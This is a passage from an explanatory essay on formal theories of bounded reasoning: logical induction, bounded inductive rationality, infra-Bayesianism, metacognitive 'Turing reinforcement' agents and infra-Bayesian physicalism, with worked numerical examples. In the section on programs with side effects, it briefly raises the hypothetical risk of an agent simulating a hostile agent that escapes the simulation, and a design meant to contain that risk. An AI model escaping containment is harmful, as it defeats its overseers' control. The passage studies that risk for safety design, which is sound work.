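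The irreflexivity problem recurs here, with traders in place of hypotheses, because a market that no efficient trader can exploit must use more computation than any of those traders. The published algorithm uses far more. Even if a day's orders covered only 20 claims and prices only had to be accurate to the cent, there would be about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and the algorithm might have to check each one against a million combinations of true and false claims.

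The market can use knowledge that takes little computing to price claims about computations that take a lot. A trader needs almost no computing to buy bets that a digit is 7 when they are priced below 10 cents and sell them when they are priced above. A Bayesian mixture could also include a simple hypothesis that gives every digit probability 1/10, but each of its hypotheses has to cover everything the agent might observe. A trader can bet on one pattern and ignore everything else. One trader might rely only on the fact that a program's output is never above 2, and another only on what an error message implies, but the market's prices come to reflect both.

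### Criticisms and a defence

Vanessa Kosoy wants guarantees about what an agent achieves. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Logical induction gives no such guarantee, since a market could price many claims correctly without any of them helping an agent choose what to do. In a forum exchange with Abram Demski, Kosoy said she could give natural models of how prediction helps an agent do well, but wasn't convinced that logic has a meaningful connection to doing well.

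The theorems also give little idea of how long the market's prices take to converge. The market would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were nonsense, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

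Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that the algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently and can't choose which questions to spend them on. An engineer who needed to know whether one calculation about a bridge was correct couldn't direct the market's resources to that calculation. Kosoy doubted that proving theorems about programs that take too long to run would achieve anything practical that a simpler approach without logic couldn't.

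The algorithm also doesn't improve the way it learns. The list of traders, their starting weights and the search for prices stay the same forever, regardless of which strategies turn out to work. This objection is only partly fair, because a trader can itself be a learning program, and the budgets favour traders that learn well. But even if a trader found a much faster way to set prices, the market would keep using its original search.

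Demski accepted that logical induction is infeasible and that people must judge mathematical claims in some other way. He valued it as an account of what judging them well means, and it had helped him understand how mathematicians form conjectures. He thought it was a separate question whether it also helps an agent earn more reward, but he did think this kind of reasoning matters for action. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games, without playing any. Similarly, an agent could practise on programs short enough to run and get better at judging longer ones.

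Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit but saw no need for formal logic, and sketched an agent that learns which programs are worth running. She also said that logical induction had influenced her move away from purely Bayesian agents. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether a standard of good reasoning is useful before anyone can connect it to reward or meet it with a reasonable amount of computation, and less about what the algorithm can do. Kosoy's demand seems right for anyone who wants to build an agent, but Demski's defence is stronger if the aim is to show that calibrated beliefs about unfinished computations are possible.

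### From prices to actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a related criterion for agents that act. In every round, the agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward in advance and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. In place of traders, it has what might be called advisers, efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. (Oesterheld and colleagues call them hypotheses, but they don't have to describe the world.)

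The criterion requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. If an adviser keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also keep testing that adviser by following its advice. The agent may keep rejecting the adviser only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. One adviser always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. Because it never breaks a promise, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least the known amount in every round. Another adviser always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its tests pay 0.5 on average, so the agent's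 estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. Further advisers that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this bound toward 0.5. Because the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn about 0.65 per round, which it can do only by taking the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.8.

The criterion also handles a choice designed to contradict the agent. The first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option here, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its program and always took the better option would face a contradiction, since whichever option it chose, the other would pay more. An agent that meets the new criterion learns to take the first option in nearly every round. An adviser that recommends the first option and promises 0.5 is always right, while one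 that recommends the second and promises 1 fails every test, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent never has to work out what the other option would have paid.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion. They also find that two such agents playing a game can settle into any joint pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes both cooperating and both defecting, so the theory allows cooperation but doesn't predict it.

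This goes some way towards the guarantee about goals that Kosoy asked for, but only for the reward in the current round. The agent ignores how its choices affect later rounds, so it can't plan. It also has to test advisers whose promises keep exceeding its own estimates, which would be dangerous where some choices can't be undone. Like logical induction, the criterion describes long-run behaviour. An agent that meets it will eventually treat distant binary digits of π like tosses of a fair coin, but it may begin by betting heavily on ones.

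## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A trader in a logical inductor can bet on one pattern and ignore everything else. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, similarly gives an agent hypotheses that can leave part of the world unspecified, and a rule for acting on them. In the founding post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (signed Diffractor and Vanessa), Appel and Kosoy accept that the real world is too complex for the agent to model exactly, and look for guarantees that hold if some of the world's properties are easy to compute.

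### A rule for half the bits

Suppose a world produces an endless sequence of bits, and every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits can be anything. They might record whether each program on a list ever halts, which no program can compute. Kosoy gave an example of this kind on AXRP.

An agent on an ordinary computer cannot hold a complete rule for that world, but it can hold a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions used as one hypothesis. Here the set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to all the even bits being 0. The set is convex because any weighted average of its members also gives probability 1 to all the even bits being 0, and so is itself a member. It is closed because it contains every distribution that its members approach arbitrarily closely.

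A short program can describe this set by giving a range for the probability that the next bit is 1. The range contains only 0 at even positions and runs from 0 to 1 at odd positions, so the program only has to check whether the position is even. Almost all members of the set are uncomputable, but the agent never has to run any of them.

Daniel Filan asked on the podcast why an agent shouldn't just average over the set. Kosoy replied that this would give a single distribution again, which would bring back the "dogmatic belief" in a world of low computational complexity. For example, an agent could average the set by treating the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin. The resulting distribution takes almost no computation, and it gives the halting sequence probability zero.

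This average still predicts every even bit correctly, but it can lose to a rival hypothesis that predicts the even bits less well. Suppose the sequence is 101010… and a rival gives each odd bit a 0.9 probability of being a one and each even bit a 0.6 probability of being a zero. The average gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the rival gives it 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the two start with equal weight, the agent favours the rival by about 2,200 to one after 100 pairs. It then gives the next even bit only a 60 percent chance of being 0, after seeing 100 zeros in a row at the even positions.

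The agent can avoid this mistake by letting the rule about even bits abstain at odd positions. The agent then forecasts odd bits using the other hypotheses, and the rule's weight stays the same. At each even position, the ratio of the rule's weight to the rival's grows by a factor of 1/0.6, so after ten pairs it is about 165 to one. The agent's total loss on the even bits cannot exceed one bit.

Abstaining works because it is equivalent to filling the gaps in the rule with the agent's own forecasts. The completed rule would be as computationally complex as the agent, like the exact rule for the farm's soil. But the agent doesn't have to run it, because a hypothesis that agrees with the agent's forecast doesn't change that forecast. An agent on an ordinary computer can therefore use a partial rule for prediction with almost no extra computation, as long as some other hypothesis covers the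 remaining bits.

### What Solomonoff induction learns

A rich enough class of complete hypotheses might learn the rule for the even bits anyway. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a version of Solomonoff induction does. In their main example, each even bit copies the odd bit before it, as the lamp copied its switch, and the odd bits can be uncomputable. If the predictor rescales its forecasts so that they add up to 1, its probability for the correct even bit approaches 1. Without rescaling, it can fail to learn this simple pattern.

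The theorem covers any pattern for which some program, given the bits so far, always either predicts the next bit correctly or abstains. The proof concerns the programs in the mixture that print the right sequence up to some point and then break the pattern. Checking each program's output against the pattern and stopping it at the first error gives a program that prints one finite string and halts. The share of the mixture's weight on programs that do this goes to zero as the stretch of the sequence they print correctly gets longer.

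Lattimore and colleagues took this last fact from an unpublished proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of that proof and bounded the errors in a different way. If a k-bit program checks the pattern, the squared errors on the patterned bits add up to at most a constant times k⁴·4^k. For a 10-bit program, that is about ten billion times the constant. The sum is finite, so the errors must shrink to zero. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without bound, though very slowly.

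The bound is much better for rules that label whatever inputs arrive. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only a little faster than k³.

So a Bayesian mixture can learn part of a world that it can't describe as a whole. But no computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, and the narrower classes that computers can use may not contain a suitable combination of rules, as the rival hypothesis example shows.

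Lattimore and colleagues also left open what happens when the pattern is random, for example when each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8. Kusum answers this for a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle, and extends the result to rules that only give a range for the next bit's probability. The proof completes each partial rule with the predictor's forecast, or with the nearest end of the range if the forecast lies outside it. The oracle puts this completed rule in the predictor's hypothesis class, so the usual bound on mixtures applies. If the ranges take 20 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the forecast will miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 690 times on average. This holds in every world that keeps to the ranges, including uncomputable ones.

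### Acting on the worst case

A partial hypothesis often doesn't determine what an action will earn. Suppose that before each bit, the agent can bet on its value, winning 90 cents if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Under the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0, betting on 0 for the next even-numbered bit earns 90 cents. A bet on an odd-numbered bit has an expected payoff anywhere between −1 dollar and 90 cents, depending on the member of the credal set.

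Infra-Bayesian agents use maximin. The value of a policy π under a credal set C is its lowest expected payoff over the members of C,

V(π, C) = the minimum of E(payoff | π, μ) over all μ in C,

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. Here, it bets on every even bit and no odd ones, which earns 45 dollars per 100 bits. When the agent's actions affect the world, a hypothesis gives a credal set for each policy. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst member.

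The agent can hold many such hypotheses and give them prior weights. As Kosoy said on the podcast, it works out the worst case under each one separately and then takes the weighted average. Suppose it gives weight 0.7 to all the even bits being 0 and 0.3 to all of them being 1. A bet on 0 for the first even bit alone is then worth 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 1, or 33 cents.

The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the highest value that any policy has under it, minus the value of the policy in question. A class of hypotheses is learnable if an agent that cares about a long enough future can bring its regret per round close to zero under every hypothesis in the class. The main guarantee follows almost at once. If the true world is a member of C, the agent's expected payoff is at least its worst case over C, so

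expected payoff ≥ the highest value under C − regret under C.

In the example, an agent that learns a class containing the rule about even bits earns at least about 45 dollars per 100 bits in the long run, whatever the odd bits are.

This guarantee requires a true partial hypothesis, but not a true complete one. The set of all distributions is always a true partial hypothesis, because it contains every possible world. But under that hypothesis any bet might lose, so it guarantees the agent only zero, which the agent could get by never betting. A more specific hypothesis guarantees more if it is true, but it is also more likely to be false.

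Some classes of hypotheses aren't learnable. If an agent faces two doors that lock behind it, one leading to riches and the other to ruin, and it can't tell which is which, then no policy has low regret under both hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent has the same problem.

### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb uses a betting game to argue that Bayesian agents need partial hypotheses. The game has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the four combinations of true answers are equally likely. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask. The player can answer yes, answer no or refuse to bet. The player wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one.

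Bob is a Bayesian. He assumes that his answer can't affect the truth, and whichever question Omega asks, he considers yes and no equally likely. He therefore expects to earn 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, and he bets. But Omega knows the true answers and can predict what Bob will say. If Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks that one. Suppose Bob would say yes to both:

| True answer to A | True answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
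|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes | no | B | −$1.00 |
| no | yes | A | −$1.00 |
| no | no | either | −$1.00 |

Bob wins only if he would be right about both questions, which has probability 1/4. His expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, or −47.5 cents. Any other pair of answers has the same expected payoff.

Bob can't fix this by choosing a better distribution of the same kind. If he believes that Omega follows the table, he expects "no" to be right three times out of four, so he switches to "no", and the real Omega switches too. Under any joint distribution of true answers and questions that doesn't depend on Bob's own answer, the more likely answer to the question he hears has a probability p of at least 1/2. His expected payoff is 2.1p − 1, which is at least 5 cents, so he always bets.

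Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations are equally likely, however Omega's question depends on them. If she plans to say yes to both questions, the table describes the worst member of her set. Every other pair of answers has a corresponding worst member, so betting on both questions is worth −47.5 cents. Betting on only one is slightly worse, at −50 cents, because Omega can ask that question exactly when her answer is wrong. Refusing both bets is worth zero, so Ingrid refuses both.

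Gelb calls this game a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The term is too strong for a single round, since Bob wins $1.10 a quarter of the time, but over many rounds a loss becomes practically certain. After 100 rounds, he has lost $47.50 on average, and his chance of being ahead is less than one in a million.

Bob can also win by waiting for the question and then tossing a coin whose outcome Omega can't predict. Whatever the question, he is right half the time and earns 5 cents on average. Ingrid would do the same if she trusted the coin, because her worst-case average would rise from zero to 5 cents. Her refusal is therefore the best policy only if no such coin is available.

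The theory makes this assumption on purpose. Diffractor and Vanessa treat a random number generator as part of the world, where it may be biased, insecure or missing. A tiny robot, for example, might have room only for a fast generator whose output others can predict. This caution is reasonable, but an agent can be too cautious. If Omega foresees the coin with probability q, tossing it earns 5 − 52.5q cents on average, so betting is better than refusing whenever q is below about 9.5 percent.

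A Bayesian who plays repeatedly could also learn to refuse. He only needs the simple hypothesis that he loses three bets out of four, whatever he answers. Gelb objects that Bob would then have to believe in an odd causal structure, since his answer can't really make itself wrong. But the hypothesis takes little computation and leads him to stop betting. The game shows only that a Bayesian loses if none of his hypotheses lets the outcome depend on his answer in this way and he has no private source of randomness.

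### A predictor that is never wrong

Ingrid protects herself from a predictor, but an agent can also benefit from one. For example, the supplier sends stock worth 10 to shops it expects to pay a tip of 1, and stock worth 2 to the others. A shop that learned only from experience ended up not tipping.

Kosoy described a partial hypothesis for such cases on the podcast. It leaves the supplier's prediction open but assigns the shop an infinite payoff if the prediction is ever false. This is consistent with everything the shop will see, because the supplier never makes a mistake. Since the shop considers only the worst case, it can ignore false predictions. The worst case is then a correct prediction, which gives the shop a payoff of 9 if it always tips and 2 if it never does. So the shop tips, without having to simulate the supplier.

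Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial way to express this. After a false prediction, the hypothesis gives an empty credal set, meaning that nothing can happen next. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinite, so the agent makes the same choice.

The version with infinite payoffs works only for policies that don't randomise. If the shop tossed a coin to decide whether to tip, every prediction would have some chance of being false. Any positive chance of an infinite payoff makes the expected payoff infinite, so tossing the coin would look better than anything else.

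The method can also fail if the shop sees the stock before it decides. Suppose the supplier sends good stock only if it predicts that the shop would tip after receiving it. Even if the shop would tip, the hypothesis allows the supplier to predict that it wouldn't and send poor stock. The good stock never arrives, so nothing shows the prediction to be false, and the worst case stays at 2. Kosoy's condition for avoiding this, pseudocausality, is that what happens can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

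### Changing one's mind after an observation

Maximin makes updating harder too. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". Its credal set allows two payoff rules. Under the matching rule, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the contrary rule, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says, and after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

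Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. This earns 0.5 on average under the matching rule and 0.75 under the contrary rule, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up earns 1 under the matching rule and 0.25 under the contrary rule, so its worst case is 0.25.

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent only updates each distribution in its set. Each word then scores 1 under one rule and 0 under the other. Both words have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

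Diffractor and Vanessa solve this by recording, for each member of the set, how much the agent would have earned in the cases that didn't happen. A tails flip would have contributed 0.5 to the average under the matching rule and 0.25 under the contrary rule. With these amounts included, the worst case after heads is again 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads". The full theory's hypotheses are therefore more complicated than credal sets. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't need the extra record, because including it would add the same amount to the expected payoff of every action.

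### Regret bounds

A long-run guarantee doesn't specify how quickly an agent will learn. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy study the speed of learning for models that assign each action a credal set over possible outcomes. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient from ordinary learning theory, which measures how much an agent can lose under a model it hasn't yet been able to rule out.

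Suppose the agent currently forecasts an average reward of 0.5 from each of two levers, but one of its models predicts an average of at least 0.7 from the left lever. If the agent pulls the left lever now and then, it either gets the higher reward or finds evidence against the model. Learning is slow when a model predicts much more reward than the forecast but differs from it only after actions the agent rarely takes.

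Appel and Kosoy define the coefficient as the smallest worst-case shortfall that the agent can achieve by choosing the probability of each action. The shortfall is the best payoff that each model guarantees minus the payoff that the agent's forecast predicts for its actions. The worst case is the mixture of models that makes this shortfall largest, among mixtures whose credal sets are on average within a distance ε of the forecast.

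Their "fuzzy" version has no sharp cutoff for more distant models. For example, a mixture can still include a model at squared distance 2ε² with weight one half, so half of that model's regret counts.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics in 2023 asked how much these guarantees add to ordinary learning theory, and whether planning for the worst case leads to sensible behaviour. On the first question, infra-Bayesianism does rule out some foolish policies that ordinary guarantees allow. One is the coin watcher's policy of pressing a useless button for as long as the flips follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses predicts will continue.

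Suppose an agent loses 10 coins whenever a one appears, and it can press a button that costs one coin and does nothing. The world produces a one at every position not divisible by a square number above 1, which is about 60.8 percent of positions. No hypothesis with a finite number of states reproduces this sequence exactly. An ordinary learner whose hypotheses all have finitely many states can therefore have low regret under every one of them and still press the button every time in this world.

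Now the agent gets the partial hypothesis that every bit at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0. This is true of the sequence and leaves the other two thirds of positions open, so an agent that never presses the button loses at most 6.67 coins per round. If the agent presses the button for as long as the bits follow the square-free pattern, it loses 6.08 coins per round to the pattern and 1 to the button, for a total of 7.08. That is 0.41 more than it needed to lose. The partial hypothesis is simple, but it is close enough to the truth that the agent can't have low regret under it and keep pressing the button.

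With less informative hypotheses, the guarantee can allow very silly behaviour. Suppose the agent knows only that the button is useless and that the bits can be anything. In the worst case every bit is a one, and the agent loses 10 coins per round. A policy that presses the button after every zero has the same worst case, because a zero saves the agent 10 coins and the button costs only one. The policy therefore has zero regret. If half the bits are zeros, an agent following it presses the button in half of all rounds, although it knows that this is useless. The guarantee does not limit how much the agent wastes of the coins it saves when the bits are better than the worst case.

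A critic illustrated this with a person who has learned that a hot stove burns but touches one to celebrate finding a coin in their pocket. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound allows this, but thought that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm would occasionally pick a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follow the best policy under it, so it would touch the stove only if doing so was useful under some plausible hypothesis.

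This answer relies on the algorithm, not the guarantee. Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the behaviour for every algorithm, but found difficulties with each version. One version might require the agent to use randomness that the world can't observe, but the theory would then handle fewer problems that involve predictors.

An agent could also hold hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be, such as "at least 30 of every 100 bits are zeros". Any such hypothesis with a fixed period fails in a world with longer and longer runs, like the one that misled the coin watcher. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life doesn't work either. If hypotheses could refer to the length of that life, one might be that the button costs a coin for the first half and pays a fortune afterwards. The agent could test this only by pressing the button for half its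 life.

The critics concluded that infra-Bayesianism improves on the ordinary guarantees, but found it unclear how detailed an agent's partial hypotheses would have to be and whether they would still fit in an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy expects a reasonable class of hypotheses to contain one that is true and informative, though not an exact description of the world. One way to build such a class is to start from all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity, and replace each one with a partial hypothesis that contains it and takes much less computation. Nobody has shown that a class built this way would be informative enough about the real world.

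Kosoy also suspected that an agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses has to keep touching the stove occasionally, however often it has been burned, because doing so might have some benefit elsewhere in a world it doesn't fully understand. That may justify a few more burns, but it doesn't justify pressing a useless button in half of all rounds.

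## An agent that can name a program and ask a computer about it

The rule for the even bits leaves the odd bits open because the agent can't compute them. If the agent suspects that a particular program generates the odd bits but is too slow to run, it could complete the rule by naming that program. In 2019, during her exchange with Demski about logical induction, Kosoy proposed an agent that can do this.

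Besides its senses and actions, the agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time and see the output. Kosoy called the idea "Turing reinforcement learning" because the learner is connected to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. She now calls such agents metacognitive. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains, theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, but Kosoy wanted to cover worlds where it can't.

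The designer of the farm's program limited every rule to one second of running time, so a rule that takes longer can't be on the list. A metacognitive agent can hold a slower rule as a hypothesis and decide later whether running it is worth the time.

### Beliefs about outputs

An infinite table could list every program beside its output, which is either 0 or 1. The agent can't have the whole table, but it can have beliefs about it. It might be certain of the entry for a program it has run, think another entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and believe that two others are equal. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of AXRP, Filan asked about programs that never stop. Kosoy replied that the table can give them any output, since the agent will never see evidence against it.

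Given the table, an agent can apply the rule "tomorrow's bit is the output of program P for tomorrow's date" with one look-up, even if P would run for a billion years. The hypothesis "the world behaves as P does" therefore takes little computation to state and to hold. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that even "the world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior" is a computationally simple hypothesis in this form. The class then contains every computable world exactly, apart from the agent's uncertainty about what programs output.

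The farm's program could hold the exact rule for its soil in the same way. The rule is that the soil is damp if it rains, or if this evening's run of the program prints a chance of rain below 30 percent. In the original example, adding the exact rule made the program slower, so it needed another rule. Here the designer needs to add only one line, because the line refers to the program in its current form, including the line itself. Kleene's theorem allows a program to refer to its own text.

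Until the run ends, the program still doesn't have its printout and can use only what it has learned from earlier runs, for example that nearly every printout in a dry July is below 30 percent.

### The uncertainty that remains

No program can fill in the whole table correctly, because a second program could use the first to look up its own entry and then output the opposite bit, as the contradicting world does.

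An agent on an ordinary computer therefore can't hold a complete and true hypothesis about the table. Its hypothesis class can now include the true world, but not the full truth about all computations, which is why *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the setting inherently nonrealizable. The agent has to use partial hypotheses about programs, such as "these two programs always give the same output". A credal set over possible tables can express that hypothesis without specifying any of the outputs.

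Kosoy also suspects that an agent can never run out of regularities to discover. She conjectures that for every true partial hypothesis about programs, there is a more informative true one that the agent couldn't reach just by adding a finite number of observed outputs to the first. She thinks this is very probable but hasn't proved it.

The earlier argument about positive weight still applies, because an agent can put all its weight on the right program and still predict no better than chance. Suppose an agent is certain that the world follows P but cannot run P because it is too slow, so it gives each of P's outputs even odds. It loses one bit per observation, as much as an agent that knows nothing. The usual bound on the loss doesn't rule this out, because "the world follows P" gives definite predictions only together with P's outputs, and the agent gives the true first n outputs a probability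 of 2⁻ⁿ.

### A slow program and a fast one

In Kosoy's main example, the world follows a program P₁, which is short but slow. A second program, P₂, gives the same outputs and runs fast, but it is long. The agent needs few observations to learn that the world follows P₁, because P₁ is short, but it can't run P₁ quickly enough to benefit. Learning from observations alone that the world follows P₂ would take a great many of them, because P₂ is long. Instead, the agent uses its spare computing time to learn that P₁ and P₂ agree, and then uses P₂ to choose its actions.

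In this invented example, a machine shows the agent one of 1,000 symbols every morning, chosen at random. The agent has one second to answer yes or no, and it earns a coin if it is right. The correct answer is the output of P₁ for that symbol, which takes ten minutes to compute. P₂ is a list of all 1,000 answers, and the agent can look one up almost instantly.

The agent starts with 32 short programs that might be P₁. After each morning's answer, it runs the remaining candidates on that morning's symbol and drops those that get it wrong. The first day's runs take 5 hours and 20 minutes, and later days take less. If each wrong candidate agrees with the machine half the time, the chance that any wrong candidate is left after ten mornings is about 3 percent. The agent then runs P₁ on every symbol and stores the results, which takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week. In under three weeks, it can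 answer correctly every time.

An ordinary agent that gives each hypothesis one second can't include P₁ in its class, so it has to fill in the list from the answers it sees. After a year it has seen about 306 of the symbols, so it still has to guess on most mornings and is right about 65 percent of the time.

Kosoy suggests making this a general requirement. The number of observations of the world should depend on how complex the hypothesis about the world is, and the number of experiments on the computer should depend on how complex the hypothesis about programs is. In the illustration, the agent needs ten mornings to learn about the world and 1,000 runs to learn about programs.

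Storing every answer works only because there are so few symbols. With 40-bit symbols, the agent would need about 20 million years to run P₁ on all of them, so it would instead have to find a pattern in P₁'s outputs and check it on a sample. If a proposed P₂ agrees with P₁ on 1,000 randomly chosen symbols, the agent can be 95 percent confident that the two differ on fewer than about 0.3 percent of symbols. That is good enough when only a coin a day is at stake, but perhaps not if one wrong answer would be disastrous.

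*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to look for such patterns with methods for learning automata, which are machines that read an input piece by piece and have a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if they can run it on inputs of their choice, and can propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. The agent's computer lets it run the chosen inputs. To find counterexamples, the agent can test its proposal on random inputs, or use it to answer real questions and treat every mistake as a counterexample.

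The number of questions these algorithms need grows with the number of states. A counter that goes up to a million has a million states, although one line of text describes it. Kosoy would like the number of questions to depend on the length of the description instead, but she lists this as an open problem.

### When a name isn't enough

If the machine gave the agent an hour to answer, the agent could run P₁ each morning and wouldn't need P₂. If the agent had only a second but had found that P₁ outputs yes for 80 of 100 test symbols, it could always say yes and be right about 80 percent of the time. If the machine paid a coin for any answer, the agent could ignore P₁. In each case the name of the program is useful, or harmless, because the agent knows enough about the output before it has to act.

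The three-line program that scrambles a number for a billion years is different. An agent could be certain that a prize depends on the last digit of that program's output. Unless someone finds a shortcut through the scrambling, the agent has a one in ten chance of guessing the digit, the same as an agent that has never heard of the program. Encryption would also leave the agent guessing if the world's program were fast but used a secret key. The agent could name the program with the right key in one line, but it has no feasible way to find that key.

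A fast equivalent program can't help the agent predict a world that always contradicts its forecasts. The agent can name this world exactly, as "the opposite of whatever I forecast". But if it trusted a fast program to give the world's next bit, it would forecast that bit, the world would output the other one, and the program would be wrong. The agent can therefore describe this world exactly and know why it can't predict it.

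A computer can't replace evidence about the world either. An agent that has to choose between the locking doors to riches and ruin can simulate opening the left one a million times, but it will find riches in about half the simulations, because they only reproduce what it already believes.

They are more useful when the agent's beliefs already contain the answer but working it out takes too long. For example, there may be far too many plans to compare, and some of their steps may be irreversible. Kosoy has sketched an agent that treats its own forecasts for each situation as programs and looks for simple regularities among them, such as a rule for which actions are safe. The agent can make any number of fatal mistakes in simulation before it acts, and then use the rule to plan. It would get close to the best plan only if such a rule exists and the agent finds it in time.

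### Programs with side effects

An agent that learns by running programs has to run many of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes, as an approximation, that most programs can run without causing irreversible harm. Under this assumption, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations.

For the delivery robot, even a harmless program uses up some of the battery, and a search that runs all night may leave it unable to deliver anything in the morning. The robot can learn that running programs drains its battery if its hypotheses allow computations to affect the world, but not if it is certain that they never do, however often the battery goes flat. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns of a worse case, in which an agent with this certainty simulates a hostile agent that then escapes the simulation.

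In a later definition, Kosoy separates experimenting from acting. One part of the agent runs programs without receiving any observations from outside, then writes a program that deals with the world. She argues that anything simulated by the first part is unlikely to learn how to attack other systems, because no information about them reaches it. This separation seems to lower the risk, but it makes learning less efficient. The agent with the machine knew after ten mornings which of its 32 programs to study. If it had to finish its experiments before the first morning, it would need to study all 32, which would take about seven months.

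### Which computations is the universe running?

A metacognitive agent still describes the world in terms of what it will observe and do. Kosoy objects that the laws of physics aren't stated in terms of anyone's observations, so the agent has to add complicated rules for translating particles and fields into what its camera shows. The agent may also give too much weight to strange hypotheses about itself. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. "The laws of physics change whenever all my pixels are black" is an absurd theory of the universe, but it is almost as short as ordinary physics when the agent describes everything in pixels.

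*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a theory without this privileged point of view. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A construction called the bridge transform uses this belief to determine which programs the universe is running.

Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a screen is meant to show a program's output, which is either 0 or 1. If the screen would show 0 if the output were 0, and 1 if it were 1, the universe is certainly running the program. If the screen and everything else would look the same either way, there is no reason to think the program is running. Now suppose the cable to the screen works with probability 0.6, and otherwise the screen shows 0 or 1 at random. Each possible output then gives a distribution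 over what the screen shows. These two distributions overlap by 0.4, so the universe runs the program with probability 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

This test relies on partial hypotheses, because the agent has to leave a program's output unspecified before it can ask what would follow from each possible output. Kosoy has said that nearly all programs would count as running all the time if each hypothesis were an ordinary single distribution.

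The agent finds itself in the universe by applying the test to its own source code. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers whether the universe would look different if its program responded to a red room by lifting the left hand rather than the right. If so, the universe is running the agent's program with a red room as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. The number of copies of the agent in the universe doesn't matter, as long as they have all seen the same things.

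The agent is thus an ordinary part of the world that its hypotheses describe. It doesn't have to predict its own choice in order to hold such a hypothesis, because it compares what would follow from each choice. But it still has to work out those consequences, which may depend on programs it can't run.

The original theory also placed an odd restriction on what an agent could want, which Kosoy called the monotonicity principle. The agent could never consider the running of a program bad in itself, even if the program simulated somebody in pain. Kosoy regarded this conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction. In the revised theory, the universe runs either both or neither of two equivalent programs, such as P₁ and P₂. An agent can still learn that a program is running, but it can't become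 confident that a program isn't running.

Kosoy has renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism", which she considers closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She also thought "infra-Bayesian" might confuse people, since the theory is only partly Bayesian. She says the theory can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a theory of physics as meaningless until someone combines it with beliefs about computations.

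### How far the theory has come

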